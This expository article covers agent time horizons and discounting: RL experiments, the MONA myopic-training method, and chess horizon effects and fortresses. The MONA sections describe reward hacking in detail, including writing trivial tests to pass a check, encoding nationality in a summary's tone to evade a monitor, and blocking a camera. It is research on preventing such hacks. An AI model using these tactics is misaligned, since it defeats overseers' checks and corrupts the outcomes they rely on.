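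Mistakes and habits also affect how people play. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played the repeated game against robots, which removed any reason to care about the partner's reward. Some still showed a persistent bias towards cooperation, and cognitive ability predicted how close people came to the best play.

The experiments are more informative about what an ideal maximiser should do when its partners are human. Embrey and colleagues calculated the expected reward of each strategy against their subjects. In the first of the easy eight-round games, the best strategy was to cooperate conditionally and start defecting in round 7 or 8. In the last of these games, it was best to start defecting in round 5 or 6. In the difficult eight-round game, it was best to defect from the start. An ideal maximiser with the same eight-round limit should therefore cooperate for several rounds in the easy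 game and never in the difficult one, because the rewards and its partners' likely behaviour are different.

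## Experiments that change the horizon of a learning agent

A computer program's horizon is a number that researchers can change while keeping everything else the same. With people, an experimenter can say how long a game will last but can't set how far ahead they look. The experiments from before 2020 used agents far weaker than today's, so they are now useful mainly for the mechanisms they isolate. Researchers have since corrected one of these findings and tried very short horizons as a safety measure.

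### Three kinds of discounting in one small environment

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues added a choice of discount functions to AIXIjs, Aslanides's software for experimenting with reward-maximising agents. Their agent knows the rules of its environment from the start, so it has nothing to learn. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible futures and concentrates on those that look promising.

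The environment is a chain. At every step the agent can take a reward of 4, which sends it back to the start of the chain, or move one place along for no reward. The sixth move in a row earns 1,000. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward gives a total of 792, and always moving along gives 33,000.

| Discounting | Setting | What the agent did | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant γ | 0.1 to 0.4 | Took only small rewards | 792 |
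| Constant γ | 0.5 | Switched erratically | Not reported |
| Constant γ | 0.6 to 1.0 | Collected every large reward | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1.0 to 1.6 | Took only small rewards | 792 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | Always planned to start along the chain one step later | 792 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 2.0 to 3.0 | Collected every large reward | 33,000 |
| Power | Weight $t^{-1.01}$ at step t | Took small rewards for about 100 steps, then a mixture, then only large ones | 15,412 |

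At κ = 1.8 the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to collect one more small reward and then make the six moves to the large one. It never began those six moves, which is the procrastination that Lattimore and Hutter's theory allows. The agent with power discounting became more patient with age, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to its growing effective horizon.

Both patterns are possible in theory, but they appeared at settings where the formulas don't predict them. In the hyperbolic formula a larger κ means more impatience, yet this agent became patient as κ rose. At κ = 1.8, setting off at once is worth 100 and taking one small reward first is worth about 89, so an exact planner would set off at once, and would start to procrastinate only at a κ of about 8. With power discounting, the large reward is worth about 164 at the first step, against about 10 for taking small rewards as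 far ahead as the planner looks, so an exact planner would never have spent 100 steps on small rewards. With a constant γ, an exact planner would switch at about 0.36, but the simulated agent still wavered at 0.5, where the large rewards are worth four times as much as the small ones.

The search method may be responsible. It selects which futures to sample by adding an exploration bonus to the estimated value of each action. Discounting shrinks the values but not the bonus, so a heavily discounted search spreads its samples more widely and is more likely to find six moves in a row by chance. That would explain why the agent found the large reward only at high κ, and only late in life under power discounting, when the weights had become small. Lamont and colleagues had to lower the bonus for power discounting because it risked outweighing the values. The environment is small enough to solve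 exactly, so a rerun without sampling could separate the effect of the discount function from that of the planner.

### Episodes that end and episodes that are cut off

Training is usually divided into episodes, and the program resets the environment after each one. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two reasons for a reset after a fixed number of steps. The time limit may be part of the task, as in a match that lasts 90 minutes, in which case there are no rewards after the last step. Or the task may have no limit, and the programmer interrupts it so that the agent can practise from many starting points. There would then have been more rewards after the last step, but the agent didn't get to see them.

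If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues show this with an environment in which the agent can stay put for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After the jump, it loses 1 at every further step. The best policy is to jump at the last step, but an agent that doesn't observe the remaining time can't identify the last step, so its best policy is never to jump.

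In another environment from the same paper, a car is in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50 per cent chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance, but also a 10 per cent chance of a crash that ends the episode. Only reaching the exit earns a reward. With plenty of time, the car should stay in the queue. With nine steps left and nine places to go, it has a 0.2 per cent chance of reaching the exit by staying in the queue and a 13 per cent chance by overtaking at every step. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to switch between the two actions, while agents without this information settled on various fixed mixtures of them.

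On 19 simulated robot tasks, adding the remaining time to the agent's input often improved the results of a standard learning method. The benefit was largest without discounting, where agents without this input often failed badly. Given the remaining time, a one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. Falling afterwards did not reduce its total reward, because the time limit had passed. This is the right behaviour if the run stops there, but it is useless if the robot is supposed to keep hopping.

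If the task has no time limit, the agent needs a different correction. Many learning methods estimate the value $\hat v$ of a situation from the next reward and the estimated value of the situation that follows, s′. Researchers call this bootstrapping. The estimate should move towards

$$\text{target}=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a cut}\end{cases}$$

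A common mistake is to use the first line at a cut as well, so the agent learns as if no reward would have followed. Suppose a task pays 1 at every step forever and γ is 0.99, so the true value is 100. If the program resets the task every 300 steps and records each reset as an end, an agent without a clock estimates the value at about 75. With resets every 50 steps, it estimates about 34. The agent in effect treats the resets as a chance that the task will end at each step, which is equivalent to using a lower γ.

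All three behaviours appear in a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move subtracts 1 from the total reward, and episodes last three steps. An agent that had no clock and treated the time limit as the true end of the task always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. With a clock, the agent stayed where it was if both goals were too far away to reach. With the corrected target, it learned from the same three-step episodes to walk to the better goal from anywhere on the grid.

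The correction also worked over much longer spans. Pardo and colleagues trained the hopping robot in episodes of a few hundred steps, and it then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. The agent trained in episodes of 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps it reached far more targets than an agent trained without the correction. The length of the training episodes therefore need not determine the agent's horizon.

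### When a shorter planning horizon works better

A designer may also shorten the horizon on purpose. One reason is that if the agent plans with an inaccurate model of its environment, looking further ahead gives the model's errors more influence on the plan (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*).

A simple bound shows the trade-off. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designer judges the agent at γ = 0.99, so the most it can earn is 100. The agent knows the rewards and plans with some γ of at most 0.99, but at each step its model predicts the wrong next state with probability ε. After t steps its prediction is still on track with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The agent's loss, compared with the best possible policy, is then at most

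$$\left(100-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)+2\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

The first bracket is the weight of the future rewards that the agent neglects by planning with a lower γ. The second is the largest possible error in the predicted value of a policy. This error counts twice because the prediction may be too high for the policy the agent chooses and too low for the best one.

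| γ used for planning | Neglected rewards | Model errors, ε = 1% | Total, ε = 1% | Model errors, ε = 0.1% | Total, ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 1.7 | 91.7 | 0.2 | 90.2 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 6.4 | 86.4 | 0.7 | 80.7 |
| 0.975 | 60 | 22.4 | 82.4 | 3.0 | 63.0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

These are worst cases, and real losses are usually far smaller. If one prediction in a hundred is wrong, the bound is lowest when the agent plans with a γ of about 0.975, even though the designer evaluates the outcome with a γ of 0.99. If only one in a thousand is wrong, shortening the horizon doesn't lower the bound.

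The same argument applies to a model that the agent has estimated from limited data. If γ is 0 and the agent knows the rewards, its choice doesn't depend on the model. As γ rises, more of the accidental features of the data can affect which policy looks best. Jiang and co-authors therefore treat a short horizon as protection against overfitting, the error of fitting a rule to noise. Later results from POMRL and HaM-World are consistent with this view.

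### Learning over several horizons at once

Instead of choosing one γ, an agent can learn values for many at the same time. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, began with an agent that may die at any step but doesn't know how dangerous its environment is. With a known, constant danger, the chance of surviving t steps is γ to the power t. If the danger is unknown, every step survived is evidence that the environment is fairly safe, so the expected chance of surviving the next step rises. For one common assumption about the unknown danger, an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving t steps is exactly the hyperbolic weight:

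$$\frac{1}{1+kt}=\int_0^1\gamma^{kt}\,d\gamma$$

The right-hand side is an average over constant discount factors. A program can therefore approximate hyperbolic values by training one neural network to learn ordinary values for several γs and then summing them with suitable weights.

Fedus and colleagues tested this in an environment where the agent makes a single choice between paths. Path number i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. The agent may die on the way, and the risk of this varies between episodes. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05, paths 4 and 5 both have the highest value, 2.22, and path 10 has a value of 1.67. Path 4 also has the highest value with a constant γ of 0.975, but the value of path 10 is then only 0.80. The hyperbolic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.57 to 2.81 for estimates that used a single γ.

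This test favoured the hyperbolic agent, because its assumption about the danger was correct. When Fedus and colleagues instead drew the danger from a uniform distribution, the agent's error was 0.235, hardly better than the 0.266 of the best single γ.

Adding hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, a strong learning program of the time for Atari video games, improved its results in 14 of 19 games. A control version that learned values for many discount factors (γ) but acted on only one of them did nearly as well. Most of the benefit therefore apparently came from predicting rewards over several time spans, and little or none came from acting on hyperbolically discounted values. Making these predictions may help the network form a better description of the game.

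In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out that this agent's plans are not time-consistent, because it applies the same weights afresh at every step.

The corrected agent keeps the preferences of the first step. If $w_i$ is the initial weight of discount factor $\gamma_i$, its weight at step t is

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{w_i\gamma_i^t}{\sum_j w_j\gamma_j^t}$$

An agent that starts with equal weights on discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 gives them 5 and 95 per cent of the total weight after five steps. It relies more and more on the longer horizon as time passes. It also needs to keep track of time, because the best action in the same situation can depend on how many steps have passed.

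Moghimi and colleagues compared agents on 50 Atari games, with ten discount factors, 10 million training steps and three runs per game.

| The corrected agent compared with | Games in which it did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected hyperbolic agent, no clock | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Uncorrected hyperbolic agent with a clock | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Agent with a single γ of 0.99, no clock | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
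| Agent that learns ten horizons but acts on the longest, no clock | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

The mean improvement over the uncorrected agent was 39.9 per cent, but only 15.7 per cent when that agent also had a clock. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from having a clock, as in the experiments of Pardo and colleagues. Consistency may not explain all of the remaining gain. The corrected agent becomes more far-sighted as a game goes on. That alone could raise its score, because the score is an undiscounted sum of rewards. An agent that had a clock and always acted on the longest horizon would test this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

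Replacing exponential discounting with hyperbolic discounting can make an agent more or less patient. In a small grid that Moghimi and colleagues solved exactly, a nearer target gave a reward of 40 or nothing with equal probability, and a target two moves further away gave 70 or nothing. An agent that maximised its expected discounted reward preferred the further target under exponential discounting with γ = 0.8, by 17.9 to 16.0, and the nearer one under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, by 10.0 to 8.75. The same change led two risk-averse agents to switch to a more distant target. Hyperbolic weights are lower than the exponential ones at short delays but higher at long delays, so the direction of the effect depends on the delays involved.

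### Training on one step at a time

Researchers have also shortened the horizon because they distrust the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not have wanted. Sometimes it takes several steps, none of which would succeed alone. For example, an agent might first weaken the check on its work and then do poor work that passes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a training method from Google DeepMind that removes the incentive for such plans, even if nobody can recognise them.

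In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for the present step:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_k+\gamma r_{k+1}+\gamma^2r_{k+2}+\dots\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r^I_k+r^A_k$$

Here $r^I_k$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_k$ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge the action before seeing its results. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

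Suppose an agent first writes tests for a piece of software and then writes the software. The overseer gives both thorough and trivial tests a reward of 1, because both are correct. The agent then earns 0.5 for the software if the tests were thorough and 1 if they were trivial. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 2 with trivial ones, so it pushes the agent towards trivial tests. MONA uses only the first step's reward when training the agent to write tests, so it removes the incentive to write trivial ones even if the overseer doesn't notice that they are trivial. An overseer who did notice could give thorough tests a higher reward.

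Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that when a MONA agent acts, its objective gives it no reason to influence any later state or reward, because none of them appears in the sum. It does have a reason to influence the overseer's present opinion.

The formula has the same form as a one-step search with a leaf evaluation, with the overseer's approval replacing everything after the present step. The risk is also the same, because the agent will follow the approval even where it is wrong. The advantage of the approval is that the agent's later actions can't change it.

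### Three test environments

In the first experiment, which used the programming task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote up to ten tests and then a program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they covered the problem. The model was already good at such tasks, so to leave it something to learn, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Under MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were better. The researchers ran each method ten times.

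In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time.

The ordinarily trained agent scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, and the monitor rarely flagged it. The agent had learned to describe the same finances in a warmer or more doubtful tone depending on where the applicant came from. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its score. In one run, the researchers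 accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality in its tone, so the penalty was not what caused the concealment.

The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera with a box can push both into the hole. Since an episode lasts at most 50 steps, the penalty for the extra steps is always smaller than the reward for the second box.

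Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon. When approval was accurate, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed the task altogether, and those with an intermediate horizon behaved as intended. A designer can therefore use a rolling limit of several steps, with approval added at its end, but a longer limit leaves more room for reward hacking. A lower discount factor γ would not replace this limit, because it shrinks distant rewards without removing them completely.

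### What a one-step horizon costs

MONA keeps an agent from learning good strategies as well as bad ones when the overseer can't understand them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. No human overseer would have approved the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA could hardly have learned it. Excluding such moves would have no benefit in Go, because the reward for winning already matches exactly what the designers want.

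The three experiments provide little evidence about the size of this cost. In each, the long-horizon agent's extra reward came mainly from a known hack, so losing that reward was an improvement. A fair measurement would need tasks where outcomes give the agent useful information that the overseer lacks. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring instead. They expected the method to become worthwhile once agents could evade monitors.

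The method also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, for example, an agent can write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. A model may also have learned to make long plans in its earlier training, and may still make them even though the training no longer rewards them.

Hacking can return if the approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues place approval signals on a scale. At the safe end, the overseer asks whether the action would help with a plan that the overseer could carry out. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases the reward on it, which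 amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A 2026 test of learned approval

Heath (2026) began *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* with the open question of which approval signals are safe enough. Heath first checked the published result for the camera environment against the original team's released data, without repeating the full training. An agent with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and accurate approval, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

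Heath then replaced the accurate approval with scores from trained classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another the probability that it belonged to the hack. The reward was the first probability minus the second. In the best of these runs the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases.

These runs used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath attributes the poor result to too little training, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes takes more skill than pushing in one, and an agent that rarely pushes in even one box has had little chance to discover the hack.

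MONA was meant to work against hacks that nobody has identified. This design loses part of that appeal, because training a classifier to recognise a hack requires examples of it. A stronger test would train the approval signal only on what the overseer understands, and run long enough for the agent to master the task.

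## What chess programs do at the edge of their search

Researchers can change the time horizon in a learning agent's objective, but they can't run that experiment on a chess program, because its objective counts a win the same whenever it comes. Chess programs differ in how far they search and in how they score the positions where the search stops. Errors in either can look like the effect of a short time limit in the objective.

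### Minimax on a small tree

A chess program using minimax search examines its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on to a chosen depth. It scores the positions at that depth and carries the scores back up the tree, keeping the best score for itself where it is to move and the worst where the opponent is to move. In the following tree, the program plays White, and the scores count material in pawns.

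```
A: queen takes a defended rook
      Black takes the queen ........ -4
      Black plays another move ..... +5
B: quiet move
      Black plays the best reply ...  0
      Black plays another move ..... +1
```

A search of two half-moves scores A at −4, the lower of −4 and +5, and B at 0, the lower of 0 and +1, so White plays B. A search of one half-move stops before Black replies. It scores A at +5, because White has just won a rook, and B at 0, so White plays A and then loses the queen.

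Real programs save time by skipping lines that cannot affect the result. Leela and AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, use Monte Carlo tree search to sample lines instead of searching them all to one depth. They too must estimate the value of positions where the game isn't over.

### Paying to postpone a loss

*Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) introduced the term "horizon effect" for the errors that arise where a search stops. Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), illustrates it with a position in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop on a4. The program searches three half-moves ahead. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black advances a pawn to c4 and wins the bishop, so the program scores this line as the loss of a bishop, worth three pawns.

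The program then finds a pawn advance that attacks Black's knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn, after which the bishop retreats to b3. The search stops after these three half-moves, before Black can trap the bishop. The program counts a loss of one pawn instead of three and plays the pawn advance.

The bishop is still under threat, so on the next move the program searches for another delay. Berliner expects it to give up a rook for a bishop, a net loss worth two pawns. If it then loses its own bishop anyway, its total loss is worth six pawns, twice what it would have lost by doing nothing. Each delay looked worthwhile because the program compared the material it gave up with the loss of the bishop, and did not detect that it would lose both. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row.

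He also described the opposite error, in which a program takes a small gain because a larger one lies beyond its search. In one endgame, White has a pawn close to promotion. Pushing it at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, but White must then checkmate with a bishop and knight, which is difficult. White could instead move the bishop to a better square first and then get a new queen. A search of three half-moves finds only the win of the knight, so the program pushes the pawn.

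### Searching on until the captures stop

The main remedy is quiescence search, which continues past the chosen depth but considers only certain moves, usually captures. Let e(p) be the leaf evaluation of position p from the viewpoint of the side to move. That side may accept this score or make a capture c that leads to position $p_c$:

$$Q(p)=\max\Big\{e(p),\ \max_{c}\big[-Q(p_c)\big]\Big\}$$

The minus sign is there because the other side moves next. In the small tree, a one-move search with quiescence would also look at Black's capture of the queen after A, and so score A at −4. The extra search always ends, because the board runs out of pieces to capture.

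Quiescence search doesn't solve the bishop problem, because Black traps the bishop with a pawn advance, not a capture. One program of the time, by Richard Greenblatt, searched its preferred line two half-moves further before accepting it. This extra search finds the pawn advance but still misses a slower threat. Berliner concluded that searching deeper could not cure the horizon effect. He wanted programs to apply the same rules in the main search and the quiescence search, or to record each threat they found and check whether it was really gone.

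Later programs still relied heavily on depth. In the 1980 world computer chess championship, the fast program Belle beat Chaos, which examined only selected moves. Marsland (1992), in *Computer Chess and Search*, treats this as evidence for deeper search, though he calls the horizon effect unresolved. Programmers also use extensions, which search forcing lines further than others. The Chessprogramming wiki gives checks as the typical case. Lecture notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* recommend this flexible depth as the most effective general remedy, ahead of more knowledge or a faster search.

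Such methods help when the position is about to change significantly, but not in a fortress, where it never does. If no capture improves the score, the formula returns the mistaken estimate e(p), and an extension only postpones it. If the defender is to move and can take a useless rook, quiescence search can make the estimate worse, because it adds the rook to the defender's score and stops before reaching the consequences of the capture.

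### Scores that stop rising

*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) measured how programs' scores for fortresses change with search depth. It took 12 positions that grandmaster Mark Dvoretsky had identified as fortresses and ran two leading programs of the time, Rybka and Houdini, at depths from 2 to 20 half-moves. In every position, both programs' scores stayed practically the same beyond some depth. In won positions, by contrast, scores normally rise with depth as the search finds ways to make progress.

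One example comes from a game between Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai. Black, who was losing, offered his queen. If White takes it with the knight, Black recaptures with a pawn and can then close the position completely. White has a queen against a bishop but cannot break through. Rybka scored this fortress at between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20, although the position is a draw.

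The programs all took the queen, although White had a slower plan that wins. Anyone can set up this position and check it, which isn't possible with the forum poster's lost puzzle.

Guid and Bratko propose treating a flat score as a warning. When the scores of the best moves stop changing as the search deepens, the program should check all the other moves for one whose score is rising, even if it is still lower. In another Dvoretsky position, White seems unable to break through but wins by sacrificing two of his three remaining pawns. With its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at depth 30. When Guid and Bratko made it compute an exact score for every move, the sacrifice ranked first at depth 17, and its score had been rising since depth 2.

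However, a flat score doesn't prove that a position is a fortress. An older version of Rybka gave every winning position with king and rook against king a score of 4.92 when it searched four or more half-moves ahead. These are elementary wins, but all the moves that kept the win had the same score, so the scores didn't distinguish the moves that made progress. At a depth of 10, starting from positions with mate in 16, the program failed to win 19 of 100 games within fifty moves against perfect defence. At a depth of 2, its scores rose as it made progress, and it won every game.

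A perfect evaluation with only three values is not always enough for perfect play. Without drawing rules, a program could keep choosing moves that preserve a winning value of 1 and never give mate. To prevent this, either the evaluation has to include the fifty-move count, so that the value drops to 0 when the program has delayed too long, or the program needs a second measure that rewards progress.

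All 12 positions were known fortresses. The study had no comparable set of won positions, so it could not show how often a flat score would wrongly suggest a fortress. Guid and Bratko asked for a larger test.

### DeepMind's Penrose positions

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, assembled 53 positions that are hard for programs. They include two by Penrose, many variations on those two, and fortresses and blocked positions from other sources. The program estimates the result, with 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a win, and solves a position if its estimate is within 0.25 of the right answer.

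The table gives the percentage of positions solved. Crystal is a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses. The conventional programs had 2 or 20 minutes per position, and AlphaZero had 1 million or 100 million simulations, each of which adds one position to its search. The team was ten AlphaZero players whose training rewarded them for playing differently from one another.

| Program | Shorter search | Longer search |
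|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3 | 56.6 |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| AlphaZero | 40.9 | 45.3 |
| AlphaZero team | 41.5 | 49.7 |

A hundred times as much search raised AlphaZero's result by only 4.4 percentage points. Of the 53 solutions that Zahavy and colleagues list, 46 are draws, so a program that answered "draw" every time would score 87 per cent and beat every result in the table. The programs do badly on these positions because they strongly tend to give a decisive score where neither side can win.

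Zahavy and colleagues then changed AlphaZero's training. A version with a smaller training budget solved 3.6 per cent of the positions. They trained it again, starting half of its practice games from positions in the test sets without telling it the answers, and it solved 96.2 per cent with the same amount of search. When they also started practice games with the fifty-move count already at 20, 40, 60 or 80 half-moves, it solved all the positions. Starting closer to the draw made it easier to learn that nothing would happen before then.

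These results show that the network can represent the right values, but the program had practised on the same positions it was tested on. In a stricter test, it trained on 36 positions and was tested on 17 others, which were Penrose's blocked position with the queen and its variations. It solved only 2. When the 17 held-back positions were instead chosen at random, so that it had practised on close relatives of most of them, it solved 15, about as many as it would have by answering "draw" every time. AlphaZero had learned about particular blockades, but there is little sign that it had learned to recognise fortresses in general.

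Small changes to the positions also suggest that the leaf evaluation is the source of the error. In Penrose's position with the queen, Black has three bishops that achieve nothing. The researchers report that a web version of Stockfish identified the draw when Black had one bishop but not when he had two. The second bishop doesn't change the result, but it raises Black's material count.

Three of the positions resemble the fortress with the offered rooks. White can give up a piece by capturing a bishop, and Black should keep the wall closed by not recapturing. The test scores only a program's estimate of the result, so it doesn't show whether the program would refuse the piece.

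### Stockfish and Leela today

Stockfish 18 came out on 31 January 2026, according to the Computer Chess Index (2026). Its developers claim that it evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". They credit a method called correction history, which adjusts the leaf evaluation during a search based on what the search has already found. If similar positions keep turning out worse than estimated, the program can lower its estimates without new training. This addresses the right part of the problem, but no independent test of the claim seems to exist. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 in the developers' tests, but these measure general playing strength and are weak evidence of how it handles rare positions.

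In January 2026, just before that release, Flohr discussed a drawn endgame in *Does bounded rationality allow draw-traps against perfect-play-seeking agents?* Black has a bishop and pawn against a single pawn, but Stockfish 17.1 put Black only about 0.56 to 0.58 pawns ahead, far less than the value of the extra bishop. Flohr wondered whether Stockfish might therefore choose this draw over a slow win with a score of 0.57. He tried to construct such a case but couldn't.

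In the same discussion, the programmer H. G. Muller suggested a simple sign of a fortress. Rooks, bishops and queens can cross the board in a move or two, so if a side has moved only these pieces for a while and achieved nothing, more moves are unlikely to help. A king needs longer, but a program can check whether the king is getting closer to its target. Another contributor, John Kominek, reported that recent versions of Stockfish use blocked positions to beat other strong programs, waiting behind the blockade until the opponent makes a mistake as the fifty-move limit approaches.

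The most systematic evidence on Leela is a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, which Zahavy and colleagues summarise. He tested several Leela networks on fortresses and on versions with pieces added or removed. Even the best network failed on some of these positions after a million simulations. In some cases the search barely explored the right move, and in others it chose that move but still evaluated the position incorrectly. Widening the search improved the results.

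### Wins that come too late

Endgame tablebases replace estimates with exact results. A program builds them by working backward from finished games, as in Zermelo's argument, until it has a result for every position with a given set of pieces. Ronald de Man published the Syzygy tables in 2013, and they have covered positions with up to seven pieces since 2018, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases*.

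Syzygy endgame tablebases take the fifty-move rule into account. In the python-chess library's documentation, *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, a win has the value 2, a draw 0 and a loss −2. A value of 1 means a "cursed win", in which one side can force mate but the other can draw under the fifty-move rule. For the other side this is a "blessed loss", with the value −1.

Cursed wins occur in many kinds of endgame. The fifty-move rule changes some results in 63 of the 135 kinds of six-piece endgame without pawns.

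The tables also store how many half-moves the winning side needs to force the next capture, pawn move or mate. As Lichess explains in *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, they look for the fastest such event, not the fastest mate. This gives a program the measure of progress that Rybka lacked with its rook. If the required number is z and the fifty-move count already stands at c half-moves, the value for the winning side is

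$$V=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z+c\le 100\\ 0 & \text{if } z+c>100\end{cases}$$

though rounding in the tables can shift the boundary by one half-move.

Osterlund (2024), in *Problem with Syzygy bases*, discusses a position with Black to move. White has a king on d4 and knights on e2 and h4, and Black has a king on b5 and a pawn on h5. The table gives z = 65.

| Fifty-move count | z + c | Result without the rule | Result with the rule |
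|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | White wins | White wins |
| 30 | 95 | White wins | White wins |
| 40 | 105 | White wins | Draw |

This position is a real win for White with a count of 0, but a cursed win with a count of 40 and the pieces on the same squares. In the second case, White cannot win against correct defence, however much computing power is available.

The whole win takes much longer than fifty moves. In a line that another contributor to the thread posted from this position, mate is still 73 moves away after nine moves. The fifty-move rule allows this because it limits only the gap between pawn moves or captures, and the count starts again after each one. A player whose objective had a fixed limit of 100 half-moves from the start, with no resets, would give this mate no value.

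The rule can also change how a player should win. A contributor to the forum thread *longest 6-man EGTB win* points out that the fastest route to mate may contain too long a gap between captures or pawn moves, in which case the winner needs a slower route where one comes earlier. The rule doesn't apply to composed chess problems, according to *More adventures with endgame tablebases*, so a cursed win still counts as a win in a problem, although it is a draw in tournament play.

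### Three causes of the same wrong score

When a chess program gives White +5 in a position that ends in a draw, the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the program searched too little, wrongly evaluated the positions where its search stopped, or didn't reach the point where a drawing rule takes effect.

| Cause | Example | Effect of searching deeper | What to change in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
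| Too little depth | The trapped bishop | The score changes when the search reaches the loss | The depth |
| Wrong leaf evaluation | The fortress in Petrosian–Hazai | The score stays the same until a drawing rule comes within range | The evaluation |
| A rule that alters the true value | Two knights, with a count of 40 | The score falls to 0 when the search reaches the end of the count | The rule or the count |

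The last two are easy to confuse. In Flohr's endgame, Stockfish's score favours Black when the count is 0 and is closer to a draw when the count is 98. In the endgame with two knights, a program without tablebases could likewise show a large advantage at first and a draw later. The early score is wrong in Flohr's endgame, which is a draw at every count, but with two knights a large advantage would be right when the count is 0. Telling the cases apart requires knowing the true value, which tablebases give for positions with up to seven pieces. Penrose's positions have more pieces, so the evidence for their value is a human argument that neither side can break through.

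The causes can also occur together. Stockfish 15 scored 14 percentage points higher on the Penrose set with ten times as much thinking time, which suggests that lack of depth was part of its problem, but it still failed on more than 40% of the positions. Crystal, which has code for fortresses, did almost as well in 2 minutes as Stockfish 15 did in 20.

### Limits of computation

None of these failures shows that a program gives less weight to distant rewards. AlphaZero's only reward is the result of the game, and its discount factor is 1, so it maximises an undiscounted sum with no time limit of its own. It still misjudged most of the Penrose positions. Further training corrected its scores without changing the rewards or the discount factor.

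An observer also cannot work out the objective from the moves. Berliner's program gave up a pawn to push the loss of a bishop beyond its search limit of three half-moves. An agent that cared only about its material three half-moves from now would correctly make the same sacrifice. Good moves don't identify the objective either, since a defender with a rolling limit of 12 steps holds the toy fortress as well as one with no limit.

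A program's record in fortresses also can't show what an ideal player with a given time limit would do, because that player would make no errors of search or evaluation, and every score in these tests reflects both kinds of error. For chess programs, at least, nobody needs to infer the objective from behaviour, because the programmers wrote it down.
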